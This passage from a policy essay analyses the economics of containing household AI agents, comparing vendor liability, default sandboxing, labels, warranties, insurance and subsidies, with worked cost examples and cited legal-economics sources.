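Another remedy is to charge for the risk in advance, because people can often afford the expected loss even when they can't afford the actual one. A model provider could charge $25 a year for an uncontained agent and $5 for a contained one. The $20 difference would more than cover the user's $12 cost of containment. But the provider would have difficulty verifying containment on a home computer, and some users would avoid the charge by running the model themselves.

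Turning isolation on by default seems more promising, since it doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay for damage after an accident. Somebody still has to do the engineering and help users when the sandbox breaks a tool. That work is a good use of public funds or donations from companies that profit from the project. Users could turn isolation off, but most people keep default settings.

### When only richer users can afford isolation

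Comparing total costs counts a dollar lost by a poor household the same as a dollar lost by a rich one. If users have to pay for isolation, a well-off family can buy a separate computer for about $310 a year, while a poorer one may run the agent on the laptop that holds its tax records. The poorer family would also have more trouble replacing a stolen $200.

Calabresi and Melamed treat efficiency and the distribution of wealth as separate reasons for choosing a rule. They also discuss *merit goods*, such as education, of which a society may want everyone to have a minimum amount. Basic isolation could be a merit good, in which case the law would require it in every plan, including free ones, and wouldn't let users give it up for a lower price. At $3 per user, this requirement would exclude few people from using agents, but one that cost $310 would exclude many.

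Vendor liability can be unfair in a different way, because everyone on the same plan pays the same price but people with more money at stake get larger refunds. Suppose incidents cost $500 for half of a vendor's users and $1,500 for the other half. The vendor's average cost is $13 per user a year, so it raises everyone's price by that amount. Each user in the first group costs it only $8, so each pays $5 a year toward protecting people who may be richer. Charging more for higher spending limits would reduce this transfer.

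### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | Problem it can fix | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor liability | Vendors ignore losses to users and outsiders | Victims who can trace the harm and afford to claim, and a vendor that can pay |
| Required defaults | Users never turn protection on | A regulator that knows which containment works and keeps the rule current |
| Labels | Buyers can't compare agents | A meaningful test and an independent certifier |
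| Compulsory insurance | The responsible party can't pay | Insurers that can check containment and set premiums accordingly |
| Subsidies | Users won't pay for protection that mostly helps others | Public money and a way to check that containment stays on |

A liability law has to settle many details, including what standard of care vendors should meet, what happens when users fail to install updates, and which software the law should cover. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) discusses these questions, drawing on a survey of 123 articles.

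Liability works especially poorly for small losses. Shavell gives an example in which an injurer could spend $1 to reduce a certain loss of $100 to a 1% chance of that loss, but the victim would have to spend $200 to sue. The victim won't sue, so the injurer doesn't spend the $1 and the loss occurs. If the injurer expected a suit, it would take the precaution, and the total expected cost, including lawsuits, would be $4. Larger damages can help. If only one victim in 20 claims, a vendor should pay 20 times the loss on each claim, or $10,000 for a $500 incident, to have the right incentive. A regulator's fine could have the same effect.

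Required defaults apply before anyone suffers a loss and don't depend on lawsuits. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety levels increase investment, but strict ones reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the model provider out of the market. A default also does little to discourage a user from connecting too many accounts.

Labels would work well in the running example, because informed buyers would pay up to $8 for containment that costs the vendor $3. If it cost the vendor $9, buyers would refuse to pay for it even though it would save everyone a combined $20, because labels can't make them care about strangers' losses.

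A warranty can provide information that a label might not. *An Economic Analysis of the Software Market with a Risk-Sharing Mechanism* finds that the share of risk a vendor accepts can signal security that buyers can't see. For example, a vendor that promises to refund users' $200 losses might expect to pay $2 per user each year with containment and $10 without. If it charges $6 extra, it earns $1 per user when it spends $3 on containment and loses $4 when it skips containment.

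Compulsory insurance works in a similar way if insurers can see which vendors contain their agents. Before adding their own costs, insurers could charge a vendor about $5 per user with containment and $25 without it. Shavell warns that if insurers can't tell the difference, requiring insurance can make vendors less careful. Insurers have little data on agent losses, so requiring insurance would be premature for most household agents.

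For agents with a commercial vendor, the best choice is probably a required default combined with partial vendor liability. The default would protect people who never open the settings, and liability would give the vendor a reason to improve on the minimum. Users who chose wider access after a plain warning, such as a card limit of $5,000 instead of $200, would bear the extra loss. If money were stolen, the bank could refund the customer first and then recover the vendor's share, as European banks can already do with licensed payment companies. The customer wouldn't have to prove which company was at fault, and the bank would have less reason to block agents whose vendors could pay.
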